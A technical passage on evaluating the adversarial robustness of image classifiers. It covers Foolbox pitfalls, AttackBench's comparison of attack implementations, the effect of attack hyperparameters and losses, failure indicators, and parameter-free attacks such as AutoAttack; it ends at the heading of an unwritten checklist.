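Since version 3.3.3, Foolbox attacks check that the images lie within the model's bounds. If the loader normalises the images but the user leaves the bounds at 0 and 1, the check fails because normalised images fall outside that range. The simplest fix is to move the normalisation from the loader to the wrapper.

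**Setting the wrong bounds.** Foolbox's bounds check doesn't catch bounds that are too wide. If the images run from 0 to 1 but the user writes `bounds=(0, 255)`, every image passes. The limit on the perturbation's size stays the same, but the attack can now produce values that no valid image contains. For example, it might raise a pixel value from 0.9 to 1.2, but saving the image would clip that value to 1, reducing the change from 0.3 to 0.1. The network then looks less robust than it is. Accuracy without an attack stays normal, so it won't reveal the error, but checking the attacked images for values above 1 will.

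The same error also distorted the distances reported by the 2017 version, because Foolbox divided each change by the width of the range. The reported largest single change was 255 times too small, and the mean squared change was 65,025 times too small.

A network that takes images from 0 to 255 needs bounds of 0 and 255, and the budget must be on the same scale. The usual l2 budget of 0.5 becomes 127.5. A user who passes 0.5 is testing a budget of about 0.002 on the 0 to 1 scale. The method `transform_bounds((0, 1))` avoids the conversion by returning a model that accepts images from 0 to 1. It adjusts the normalisation to match, so a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of 63.75 become 0.5 and 0.25.

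### Versions and reporting

Rauber and colleagues (2017) ask users to report the Foolbox version, the images, the attacks, the criterion, the distance measure and any settings changed from their defaults. Foolbox and CleverHans both use three-part version numbers, but in Foolbox a change in the second number can also mean that benchmark results have changed, so results from versions 3.2 and 3.3 may not be comparable.

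Foolbox releases that change only the third version number can still change results, although they aren't supposed to. Version 3.3.3, for example, corrected AdamPGD, which until then had not used Adam at all. It is therefore safer to report the full version number.

Default settings are also worth reporting because they change between versions. DDN took 10 steps by default in Foolbox 3.0.2 and now takes 100. With the current starting length of 1 and changes of 5% per step, ten steps can shorten a perturbation only to about 0.6. Rony and colleagues' 100-step runs reached an average of 0.15 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Only part of this difference would show up in the success flags, because Foolbox shortens the perturbation to each budget and tests it again, but the raw distances would be several times too large.

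### Maintenance in 2026

As of June 2026, the latest release on PyPI was 3.3.4, which the package-security service PyUp dates to 4 March 2024. It added MI-FGSM, a sign-step attack with momentum, and a wrapper for expectation over transformation. The wrapper averages a model's output over random transformations so that attacks can get usable gradients from models that randomise their inputs.

Development has stopped, at least for now. In June 2026, ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* page for Foolbox showed 29 open issues and no commits, new issues or pull requests in the preceding year. The project also depended heavily on Rauber, who made about 1,020 of its 1,437 commits. According to the README, Foolbox was tested with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3 and should work with newer versions, but nobody is systematically checking this.

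Foolbox still has many more users than CleverHans. PyPI recorded 13,827 downloads in the month before the ecosyste.ms count, about eight times CleverHans's figure from late 2025, though automated installations inflate such numbers. In April 2026 conda-forge, another package source, still offered Foolbox 3.3.1, which lacks the bounds check, the Pointwise attack and the AdamPGD correction.

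## Comparing implementations across libraries: AttackBench

By default, Foolbox runs the Carlini–Wagner attack for far more steps than CleverHans does, so a difference in their results wouldn't show which implementation is better. AttackBench gives every implementation the same number of queries and compares the perturbations they find. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors. They report 815 experiments on nine networks, although the runs they list add up to 650 (102 implementations on each of five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 on each of four ImageNet networks).

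Besides Foolbox and CleverHans, the benchmark covers four libraries:

- AdvLib (Adversarial Library), by Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, is the only one of the six whose fixed-budget attacks accept a different budget for each image.
- ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), which researchers at IBM released in 2018, contains defences as well as attacks.
- TorchAttacks, by Hoki Kim, is a collection of attacks for PyTorch.
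- DeepRobust, by Li and others, offers attacks and defences for PyTorch.

### How a test runs

AttackBench wraps each network in code that counts the forward and backward passes for every image. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve its result. Most attacks use one forward and one backward pass per step, so the limit allows them about 1,000 steps. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial image that the attack produces during its run.

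Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD run ten times to search over perturbation budgets, splitting the 2,000 queries among those runs. The search starts at a budget of 100 for l0, 10 for l1 and 1 for l2.

The tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. One of the CIFAR-10 networks has no defence, one has a certified defence, two were adversarially trained, and one uses k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients. The ImageNet networks are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

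### The optimality score

For each network, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, which serves as the reference. The score of a single attack is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the reference curve)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0.

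Suppose ρ is 0.95, ε₀ is 2.5, and the areas are 1.5 for the tested attack and 1.0 for the reference. Then ρ·ε₀ is 2.375, and the score is (2.375 − 1.5)/(2.375 − 1.0) = 0.875/1.375 ≈ 0.64.

The area under a curve equals the average distance the attack found, if images that the network already misclassified count as 0 and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀. The score depends heavily on the hardest image, because that image sets ε₀. If the reference distances on four images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a weaker attack that finds 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8 scores 0.33. If both distances on the last image were 2.8 instead, the weaker attack would score 0.83, although its distances on the other three images would still be twice the reference distances. An attack can thus score above 0.9 even if its perturbations are much longer than necessary on many images.

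Cinà and colleagues average an attack's scores over the networks for each dataset and rank attacks by that average, which they call global optimality.

### The highest-scoring attacks

The table gives the top five attacks for each norm, with their scores as percentages.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2, PGD-l0 66.7, PDPGD 39.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2, PDPGD 53.6, PGD-l0 39.2 |
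| l1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD-l1 90.9, FMN 90.4, targeted APGD 85.4, EAD 70.0 | APGD-l1 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8, ALMA 92.5, EAD 90.7 |
| l2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2, PDGD 91.7, FMN 90.8 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, basic iterative method 97.3, FMN 97.1, APGD 95.9 |

VFGA is a fast sparse attack that stops early, PDGD is closely related to PDPGD, and ALMA is an augmented Lagrangian attack. Targeted APGD targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

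σ-zero has a clear lead in l0, but the top five l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 are only about two points apart. DDN and APGD tie there because each did better on one unusual network. On the network with the certified defence, which classifies only 39% of images correctly even without an attack, DDN scored 88.7 and APGD 81.1. On the k-winners-take-all network, DDN scored 83.2 and APGD 92.8. Their scores on the other three networks differ by at most 1.3 points.

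The average also obscures excellent results on individual networks. ALMA had the highest l2 score on the newest adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at 98.4, and came within a tenth of a point of the best on the undefended one. It missed the top five because it scored only 37.6 on k-winners-take-all and 62.5 on the other adversarially trained network. On a network like the newest one, ALMA would do better than its ranking suggests.

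Some attacks with slightly lower scores are much faster. On ImageNet, APGD-l1 beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took about three times as long. EAD scored 90.7 using about 600 of its 2,000 queries and less than a quarter of PDPGD's time. VFGA was the fastest l0 attack, but it fooled the ImageNet networks on only 63.6% of images, even with no limit on the number of changed values.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient, or otherwise separate its size from the step size, and that none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. These attacks differ in many other ways, so the pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that these features help.

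### Differences between versions of one attack

The next table gives Cinà and colleagues' scores for five l2 attacks, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks. A dash means they report no result for that combination.

| Attack | Authors' code | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | – | 82 | 79 | 78 | 69 | 65 |
| FMN | 89 | 91 | 54 | – | – | – |
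| APGD | 93 | 91 | – | – | 72 | failed |
| PGD | – | 55 | 80 | – | 82 | 83 |
| Basic iterative method | – | – | 88 | – | 23 | – |

AdvLib had the best Carlini–Wagner and FMN implementations but by far the worst PGD of these four, so a library's good reputation doesn't guarantee that it implements every attack well. Foolbox's l2 version of FMN also did much worse than the others. It fooled the networks on every image except some for the certified defence, but its perturbations were longer. The paper doesn't explain this gap, and Foolbox's l1 version of FMN matched the original almost exactly.

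**Restarts.** Under l1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 in the original code and about 26 in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute the drop to ART's default of five random starts instead of the original's one. With one start, each of the ten runs in the budget search can use about 200 queries. If a run uses all five starts, it takes about 1,000 queries, so the query limit allows only two runs. For example, the search may stop after trying budgets of 10 and 5, even if a budget of 1 would have been enough.

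Restarts probably don't account for the whole l1 gap, since ART's version scored only 21 points below the original under l2. The results list the ART attack as APGD and the original as APGD-l1, so the l1 comparison may involve two different algorithms. APGD-l1 has a special step and projection that the general method lacks.

On ImageNet under l2, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9 and the original implementation scored 36.2. By default, the original uses cross-entropy loss and AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. But on CIFAR-10 the original scored two points higher than AdvLib's version. The loss may matter more on ImageNet, or the original may have had some other problem there. Running both versions with the same loss would show whether the loss explains the gap. The paper's ranking table lists the two as giving similar l2 results on ImageNet, which conflicts with these scores.

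**Extra backward passes.** Some implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack and of FAB, a minimum-norm attack, compute the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference, which doubles the number of backward passes per step. ART's version of EAD used about five backward passes for every forward pass, so it reached the query limit after far fewer steps than Foolbox's. ART's version scored 53 on CIFAR-10 and Foolbox's scored 70. Without a query limit, the extra passes would make the test slower but would not lower the score.

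AdvLib has two entries for DDN. One is marked "NQ", which probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that it skips DDN's rounding step. On one adversarially trained network, where the smallest perturbations are very short, the NQ version scored 98.0 and the other scored 82.4. If rounding is the reason, the second version scored lower partly because it produces images that a file can store.

### Foolbox and CleverHans in the ranking

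Foolbox implementations appear at both ends of the ranking. Its DDN shared first place in l2 with AdvLib's, its FMN matched the original implementation in l1, and its EAD was the best version of that attack. But three of the five lowest-scoring l1 implementations on CIFAR-10 came from Foolbox: PGD (55.6), Brendel–Bethge (38.0) and the fast gradient method (28). In l2, the bottom five included its DeepFool (40.6), Brendel–Bethge (30.9) and fast gradient method (about 38).

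Some of these low scores reflect the attack algorithm rather than bad code. The fast gradient method takes a single step, and DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so neither searches thoroughly for the shortest perturbation. Foolbox's DeepFool scored almost the same as the original implementation.

CleverHans has no entries in the top five. Under l2, it supplied only the Carlini–Wagner attack and the fast gradient method, which was among the worst. Its Carlini–Wagner attack had about the same average score as Foolbox's but was less reliable. On the k-winners-take-all network, it succeeded on 59.8% of images, compared with 99.3% for Foolbox's version. The CIFAR-10 results include no CleverHans attack under l0 or l1. The paper lists JSMA among the attacks it covers, but none of its six sets of l0 results is for JSMA.

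Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under both the l1 and l2 norms, even though perturbation size was unlimited. That figure overstates the attack's success because it includes images that the network had misclassified before the attack.

| CIFAR-10 network | Misclassified before the attack | Success rate, l2 | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 |
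| Certified defence | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, older network | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 |
| k-winners-take-all | 34.5% | 34.6% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, newer network | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 |

On four of the five networks, the attack fooled almost no image that the network had classified correctly, and it computed almost no gradients despite making more than 600 forward passes per image. This is probably because it couldn't find a misclassified starting image for some members of each batch, so it never reached the part of the algorithm that uses gradients. Starting from real images solved a similar problem in Cinà and colleagues' l0 experiments. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the Brendel–Bethge algorithm itself, but it is a good reason not to use Foolbox's default start.

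### Coding errors

Cinà and colleagues announce five programming errors in their introduction but describe only three:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if any image in the batch still has its correct label after the search for a starting point.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool fails on a batch if an image's label number equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's l0 version of FMN crashes during the projection step, because it tries to read a position outside an array.

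Silent failures are more dangerous than crashes, because a user who sees only the final robust accuracy may conclude that the network withstood a strong attack. In the l2 tests, for example, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so its success rate equalled the share of images that each network already misclassified.

With no limit on perturbation size, a working attack should succeed on nearly every image. TorchAttacks' APGD and Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge both fail this check.

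### Objections to the method

The reference consists of the best perturbations found so far, which may be much larger than the smallest that exist. An attack's score can also fall when a new attack finds smaller perturbations. If a new attack reduced the reference area in the earlier example from 1.0 to 0.8 with ε₀ unchanged, the tested attack's score would fall from 0.64 to 0.56, even though its own perturbations had not changed.

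Cinà and colleagues reply that their reference combines more than 100 implementations, while earlier papers typically compared fewer than ten attacks and didn't combine them. They also designed AttackBench so that a developer can submit a file of distances for a new attack, and the benchmark recalculates all scores without rerunning the old attacks. It identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its pixel values, to ensure the results refer to the same images.

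AttackBench's comparison is strongest for l2, where it covers 42 implementations on CIFAR-10. For l0, the reference used to judge attacks comes from six implementations of five attacks, which do not include Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD or Brendel–Bethge. σ-zero found the sparsest perturbation for most images, so it is largely judged against its own results. AttackBench also measures l0 distance by counting changed colour values, as σ-zero does. This puts PGD-l0 at a disadvantage because it selects whole pixels.

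The reference is doubtful in every norm for networks that mask gradients, because all the attacks use gradients. Earlier tests of k-winners-take-all under l1 showed that a black-box attack can do far better on such a network. Cinà and colleagues mention black-box attacks as a possible extension.

AttackBench also shares authors with σ-zero, DDN, FMN and AdvLib, so those authors have a stake in the results. This is no reason to dismiss the ranking, since the code is public and the leading l1 attacks come from other groups, but an independent replication would be useful.

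**Default settings.** Cinà and colleagues ran each implementation with its default settings, changing only the step counts to fit the query limit. They argue that this avoids mistakes in configuring other people's attacks. It also matches how many people use a library. But the scores then depend on the defaults as well as the algorithm, and the ART and Brendel–Bethge results show how much a single default can matter. A low score is therefore a reason to check the settings before rejecting the algorithm.

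AttackBench adds a search over budgets to fixed-budget attacks, so they have to divide their queries among ten budgets, though they were designed to spend them all on one. Cinà and colleagues point out that APGD still ranks near the top, so the search can't be a severe handicap. That is true for APGD, but the search may still hurt slower attacks, which may need more than 100 steps per run. The ranking also doesn't predict which attack would work best at a single budget.

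**Scores for failed attacks.** Some of the published scores don't fit the formula, and the paper doesn't explain why. TorchAttacks' APGD found no new adversarial images, so its l2 score should be 0 on every network, but its published scores are between 56 and 71. As a result, it isn't among the five worst l2 implementations, but Foolbox's DeepFool is, despite succeeding on 98.6% of images. Scores for other implementations with many failures may also be too high, including the Carlini–Wagner attacks in CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. The top-ranked implementations succeeded on almost every image, so this problem shouldn't affect their ranking.

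### Updates since the original paper

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, the follow-up by Cinà and colleagues, names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent attacks and warns against using library code without checking it. It presents no new experiments. It attributes the l1 score of 90.9 to AdvLib's APGD, but the detailed results support the original paper, which attributes the score to the authors' code. AdvLib's version averaged about 81.

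Cinà and colleagues promised a continuously updated leaderboard. In August 2025, the front page of the AttackBench website still gave the paper's totals of 20 attacks, 102 implementations and 815 comparisons, and showed no ranking or newer attacks.

*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, later turned the benchmark into a Python package for PyTorch 2.4 or newer. It gives attacks from different libraries a common interface, so a user can compare several versions of an attack on the same model. Its list of supported attacks leaves out σ-zero, the top-ranked l0 attack, and marks DeepRobust's DeepFool as not yet working. DeepRobust also works only with Python 3.9 because of old dependencies.

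In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AttackBench, addressed two of its limits. AttackBench scores each attack alone, although different attacks may succeed on different images, and it gives each the same number of queries, although some stop improving early. The new method builds an ensemble, starting with no attacks and repeatedly adding queries to whichever attack raises the ensemble's average score most per query. The team chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, and the average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

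The best ensemble did not include the best single attack. DDN, first in AttackBench's l2 ranking, was available but received no queries at any of the three ensemble sizes. ALMA, which missed the l2 top five on both datasets, received 1,000 of the 4,000 queries in the smallest ensemble. An attack with lower average performance can add more to an ensemble if it succeeds where the others fail. The two studies used different networks and slightly different pools of attacks, so this result doesn't show that DDN is a weak attack.

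Scionis and colleagues also modified APGD so that it no longer needs the added search. Their version, APGD-min, changes its budget during a single run, much as FMN does. For l1, it keeps the exact projection onto the ball and the box. It received queries in every l1 and l2 ensemble.

The new reference is still only the best result from a chosen pool of attacks, none of which are black-box. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably test defences that mask gradients.

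## Why attack success depends on hyperparameters

An l2 attack that starts from the original image and takes 20 steps of size 0.01 can move the image by at most 0.2, so it misses every adversarial example farther away, even if its budget is 0.5. In the ten-image example from the Foolbox section, this attack would leave at least 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, whereas DDN left 40%.

A random start hardly helps, because in an image with thousands of values, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that changes the label. The 20 steps still have to cover nearly the whole distance.

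An attack's hyperparameters are the settings the user chooses before it runs. They include the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts, the loss, the penalty weight, the sparsity of each step and the starting point. A poor choice of any of them can make a weak network look robust.

### Step size and the returned point

Steps can also be too large. Suppose the loss along a line peaks at a distance of 0.43, and the network misclassifies the image only between 0.42 and 0.44. With steps of 0.1, the attack reaches 0.4 and then alternates between 0.5 and 0.4 indefinitely. If the attack halves its step and continues from its best point so far, it reaches 0.45. After another halving it reaches 0.425, which fools the network.

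Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built APGD to do this automatically. Its first step size is twice the budget, enough to cross the whole l2 ball. It reviews the step size after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the run, and halves it in either of two cases:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
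- The attack kept its step size at the last review, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss. The user chooses only the number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained against l∞ attacks. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy, the version that most often did best lowered average robust accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD lowered it to 54.0%. APGD's automatic step sizes therefore gained less than a point on average over a sensible fixed step, though the gap can be far larger when the fixed step is badly chosen. APGD failed to beat the best of the six on 11 networks, mostly ones that masked gradients, where the largest fixed step worked best.

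An attack that jumps back and forth may find an adversarial example and then leave it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022) that the PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks return the last point of the run, even if an earlier one fooled the network. When they repeated the original test of k-winners-take-all, this happened on 23% of images. Wrapping the attack in code that saves the best point fixes this.

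### The loss and its scale

The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The true class's weight is its probability minus 1, and every other class's weight is its probability. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the weights are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. On a distilled network, whose logits are about 100 times larger, all three weights can round to zero, which makes the gradient zero.

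Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change any of its decisions. Before the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective, but afterward PGD estimated the network's robustness much more accurately. In their main test, the same network had 81.3% accuracy without an attack, 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 41.2% under APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.

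The logit difference does not vanish, but it grows with the logits. This matters most for attacks with a penalty weight. In the linear example used for the Carlini–Wagner attack, the weight c had to be at least 0.16. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers that threshold to 0.016 without moving the decision boundary. A value of c that works for one network can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

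The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing by another difference:

DLR = −(logit of y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. For 50, 30 and 10, it is −20/40, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive once the prediction is wrong. The loss needs at least three classes.

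The version for a target class t replaces the highest other logit with the logit of t, and the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. For logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the third class as the target, it gives −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89.

PGD ignores a constant factor in the loss if it normalises the gradient or uses only its sign, so the plain logit difference often works about as well as DLR. Over the 43 l∞ networks, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit difference and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. In the most extreme failure, a network kept 89.5% accuracy under cross-entropy but 0% under targeted DLR.

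The choice of loss mattered much less on networks trained for l2 robustness. On five such CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy left robust accuracy only 0.1 to 1.8 points higher than targeted DLR did. I suspect the small gap is due more to these particular networks than to the l2 norm, since cross-entropy has also failed in l2 attacks on distilled networks.

DLR can also fail. When Pintor and colleagues ran APGD against a defence that rejects suspicious images, robust accuracy fell to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. The network gave nearly equal scores to all classes, so the denominator of DLR was close to zero and the loss saturated. Against another defence that detects attacks, robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

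The loss also interacts with the other settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) tested FMN with different combinations of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network had 76% to 78% robust accuracy when FMN used the logit difference, and 90% to 100% when it used cross-entropy. A second network had 76% to 94% with cross-entropy. But in 2024, Mura and colleagues used a version of the attack with a different step rule and tuning method, and got 65.8% on the second network with cross-entropy, close to their best result of 65.2%. The loss alone therefore can't explain why the attack was weaker on that network in 2023.

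### Sparsity, penalty weight and starting point

SLIDE is an l1 attack that changes a fixed share of an image's values at each step, normally 1%. In their 2021 l1 tests, Croce and Hein tried five shares on twelve CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the networks at a budget of 12.

| How the network gets its robustness | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
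| Training on APGD-l1 | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Training on l2 attacks | 49.6% | 40.0% | 35.1% | 47.4% | 67.4% |
| Training on l∞ attacks | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% |

Changing the default percentage of values worked best on eight networks, changing 3% on three, and changing 0.1% on one. Training had included l1 attacks for all three networks where 3% worked best. Compared with the default, changing 10% of the values made the attack slightly stronger on the first network in the table, but made the l∞-trained network appear four times as robust.

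SLIDE was less effective than APGD-l1 on eleven of the twelve networks, all except k-winners-take-all, even when the share of values it changes at each step was tuned for each network. APGD-l1 adjusts its sparsity as it runs. The best share for SLIDE also depends on image size, and for ImageNet Croce and Hein used 0.1%, or about 150 values.

The penalty weight and the starting point can matter just as much. The best penalty weight c for the Carlini–Wagner attack varies widely between images, and the Brendel–Bethge attack can fail on most images when it starts from noise. Success is less sensitive to some other settings, such as σ-zero's smoothing constant.

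### More steps or more restarts

Extra computation usually helps, but it helps some attacks much more than others. Croce and Hein ran four older l1 attacks with a small and a large budget of steps. The table gives robust accuracy for the l2-trained network above.

| Attack | Small run | Robust accuracy | Large run | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | 100 steps | 35.1% | 10 × 100 steps | 30.6% |
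| Brendel–Bethge | 100 steps | 36.8% | 10 × 100 steps | 27.5% |
| EAD | 9 × 100 steps | 40.3% | 9 × 1,000 steps | 36.4% |
| ALMA | 100 steps | 46.4% | 1,000 steps | 34.7% |

Of the four attacks, SLIDE was the strongest in small runs and Brendel–Bethge was the strongest in large ones. ALMA also overtook EAD with more computation. A ranking of attacks therefore applies only to the amount of computation used to produce it.

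How an attack divides its steps between runs also affects its success. Brendel–Bethge runs for 1,000 steps by default, but Croce and Hein report that ten runs of 100 steps gave much better results. A long run can use most of its steps searching a poor region, while a new starting point may lead to a better one.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't always make it stronger. On one l∞-trained network, robust accuracy under EAD rose from 25.1% to 26.2% when each of EAD's nine rounds had ten times as many steps. A longer round can change which values of c succeed, which then changes the rest of the search.

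In their study of capped attacks, Shirian and colleagues measured how restarts affect APGD-l1. On 700 ImageNet images that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly, the success rate rose from 88.7% with one run to 92.4% with five, which reduced the share of images that seemed robust by about a third.

Even five runs missed some adversarial examples. Capping the change to each value at 64/255 only removes options, yet five runs with the cap succeeded on 94.4% of the images, more than five runs without it.

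On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, five restarts raised APGD-l1's success from 95.6% to 98.1%. Running FMN for 500 steps instead of 100 raised its success only from 96.0% to 96.4%. FMN had apparently almost converged, but to a lower success rate than APGD-l1 reached with restarts.

### Indicators of attack failure

A user who sees only high robust accuracy can't tell a robust network from a failed attack. Pintor and colleagues devised six checks for signs of failure in the attack's run.

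| Warning sign | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | A layer has no useful derivative | Replace that layer's derivative with a simple approximation |
| The loss varies by 10% or more among points within 0.001 of the image | Random or noisy gradients | Average the gradient over many nearby points |
| An earlier point fooled the network but the last one does not | The code returns the wrong point | Return the best point |
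| The best loss is still improving at the end | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Adjust both |
| The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails with no limit on perturbation size | The loss leads into a region with no adversarial examples | Change the loss |

The fourth check divides the improvement in the best loss over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and a ratio of 1% or more triggers the warning. For example, if the best loss improved by 5 in total and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, the ratio is 4%.

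They applied the checks to seven published defences, using 100 images each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original type of attack, under APGD with each loss, and after the remedies.

| Defence | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
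| Diverse ensemble of networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on attack behaviour | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual images | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The simplest fix was for the attack on the ensemble of networks. The ensemble's designers had used ten PGD steps, and increasing this to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero. For k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, which takes far more computation. Even then, two of the warning signs remained on some images, so the defense's true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

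The checks raised no warning for an ordinary network or for an adversarially trained one. But Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that others had already broken, so the experiment shows that the checks catch known mistakes but doesn't show how many unknown ones they would find.

They also tested six newer robust networks and call all six evaluations unreliable, because the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each. That may be right, but they did not produce a stronger attack on any of the six, so the size of any error is unknown. They acknowledge that an evaluation with no warnings can also be unreliable, because a different attack could still succeed.

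### Tuning the attack for each network

HO-FMN automates the choice of settings for FMN. Mura and colleagues combined three losses (cross-entropy, logit difference and DLR) with four ways of taking steps (Adam, AdaMax, and gradient descent with either of two step-size schedules), which gave twelve configurations.

For each configuration, Bayesian optimisation searches for good numerical settings, such as step size and momentum:

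1. Run the attack with eight roughly evenly spread sets of settings, and record the median perturbation size for each.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the median for any other settings, along with how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Try the settings that offer the best combination of a small predicted median and high uncertainty, which could hide a better result.
4. Add the result to the model and repeat, up to 32 trials in total.

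Mura and colleagues tested nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, using different images for tuning and testing. They tested up to three of the best configurations on each network, and the strongest lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 4 points more than ordinary FMN did. It also beat the better of two APGD versions on all three ImageNet networks and on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, where the margin was 0.1 to 1.4 points. With 1,000 test images, 0.1 points is a single image, so the smallest margins mean little.

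Gradient descent with a smoothly decreasing step size and the DLR loss was among the top three configurations on every CIFAR-10 network. But its best initial step size varied from 0.03 to 0.30, and 0.03 was the smallest value in the search range.

Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds for a batch of 128 images, while running one attack took 7.5 seconds. Tuning all twelve configurations would take close to an hour, and each new network needs its own search. Mura and colleagues tested only l∞ and left l0, l1 and l2 to future work. The evidence on SLIDE and the Carlini–Wagner attack suggests that tuning could matter even more for those norms, but this is a guess.

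Tuning an attack has no natural stopping point, and the designer of a defence has little reason to continue once the defence looks robust. Tuning also can't find a change to the attack that isn't among the options searched, such as averaging over a defence's randomness.

### Parameter-free attacks and ensembles

A parameter-free attack applies the same rules to every network, so nobody can weaken it by choosing bad settings. Croce and Hein combined APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with targeted DLR, the minimum-norm attack FAB and Square Attack to make AutoAttack. They ran it on 49 networks from published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8.

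The objection to fixed rules is that they suit the defences known when the rules were written. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an attack with default settings may do badly against a new defence, even if it was strong against earlier ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen published defences. For most of them, the researchers wrote a better loss for that defence and revised it as they learned why earlier attempts had failed.

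Pintor and colleagues' results support the objection. With its better loss, APGD left 28% robust accuracy on k-winners-take-all and 51% on JPEG compression. Attacks adapted to those defences left 9% and 1%. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

An ensemble protects against the failure of any one attack. In the AutoAttack tests, depending on the network, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best of the four attacks, Square Attack up to 70, FAB up to 59, and APGD with targeted DLR less than 12.

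Running an ensemble of attacks takes more computation, much of which may achieve nothing. All six l2-trained networks had the same robust accuracy under the ensemble as under targeted APGD alone. An ensemble also needs varied attacks, because ten versions of PGD may all fail for the same reason without revealing it.

These approaches work best together. AutoAttack, or its l1 version, gives a baseline that doesn't depend on the user's choices. The failure indicators can then show which setting to change, and an attack written for the defence can test whatever makes that defence unusual.

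### A checklist for a sound test

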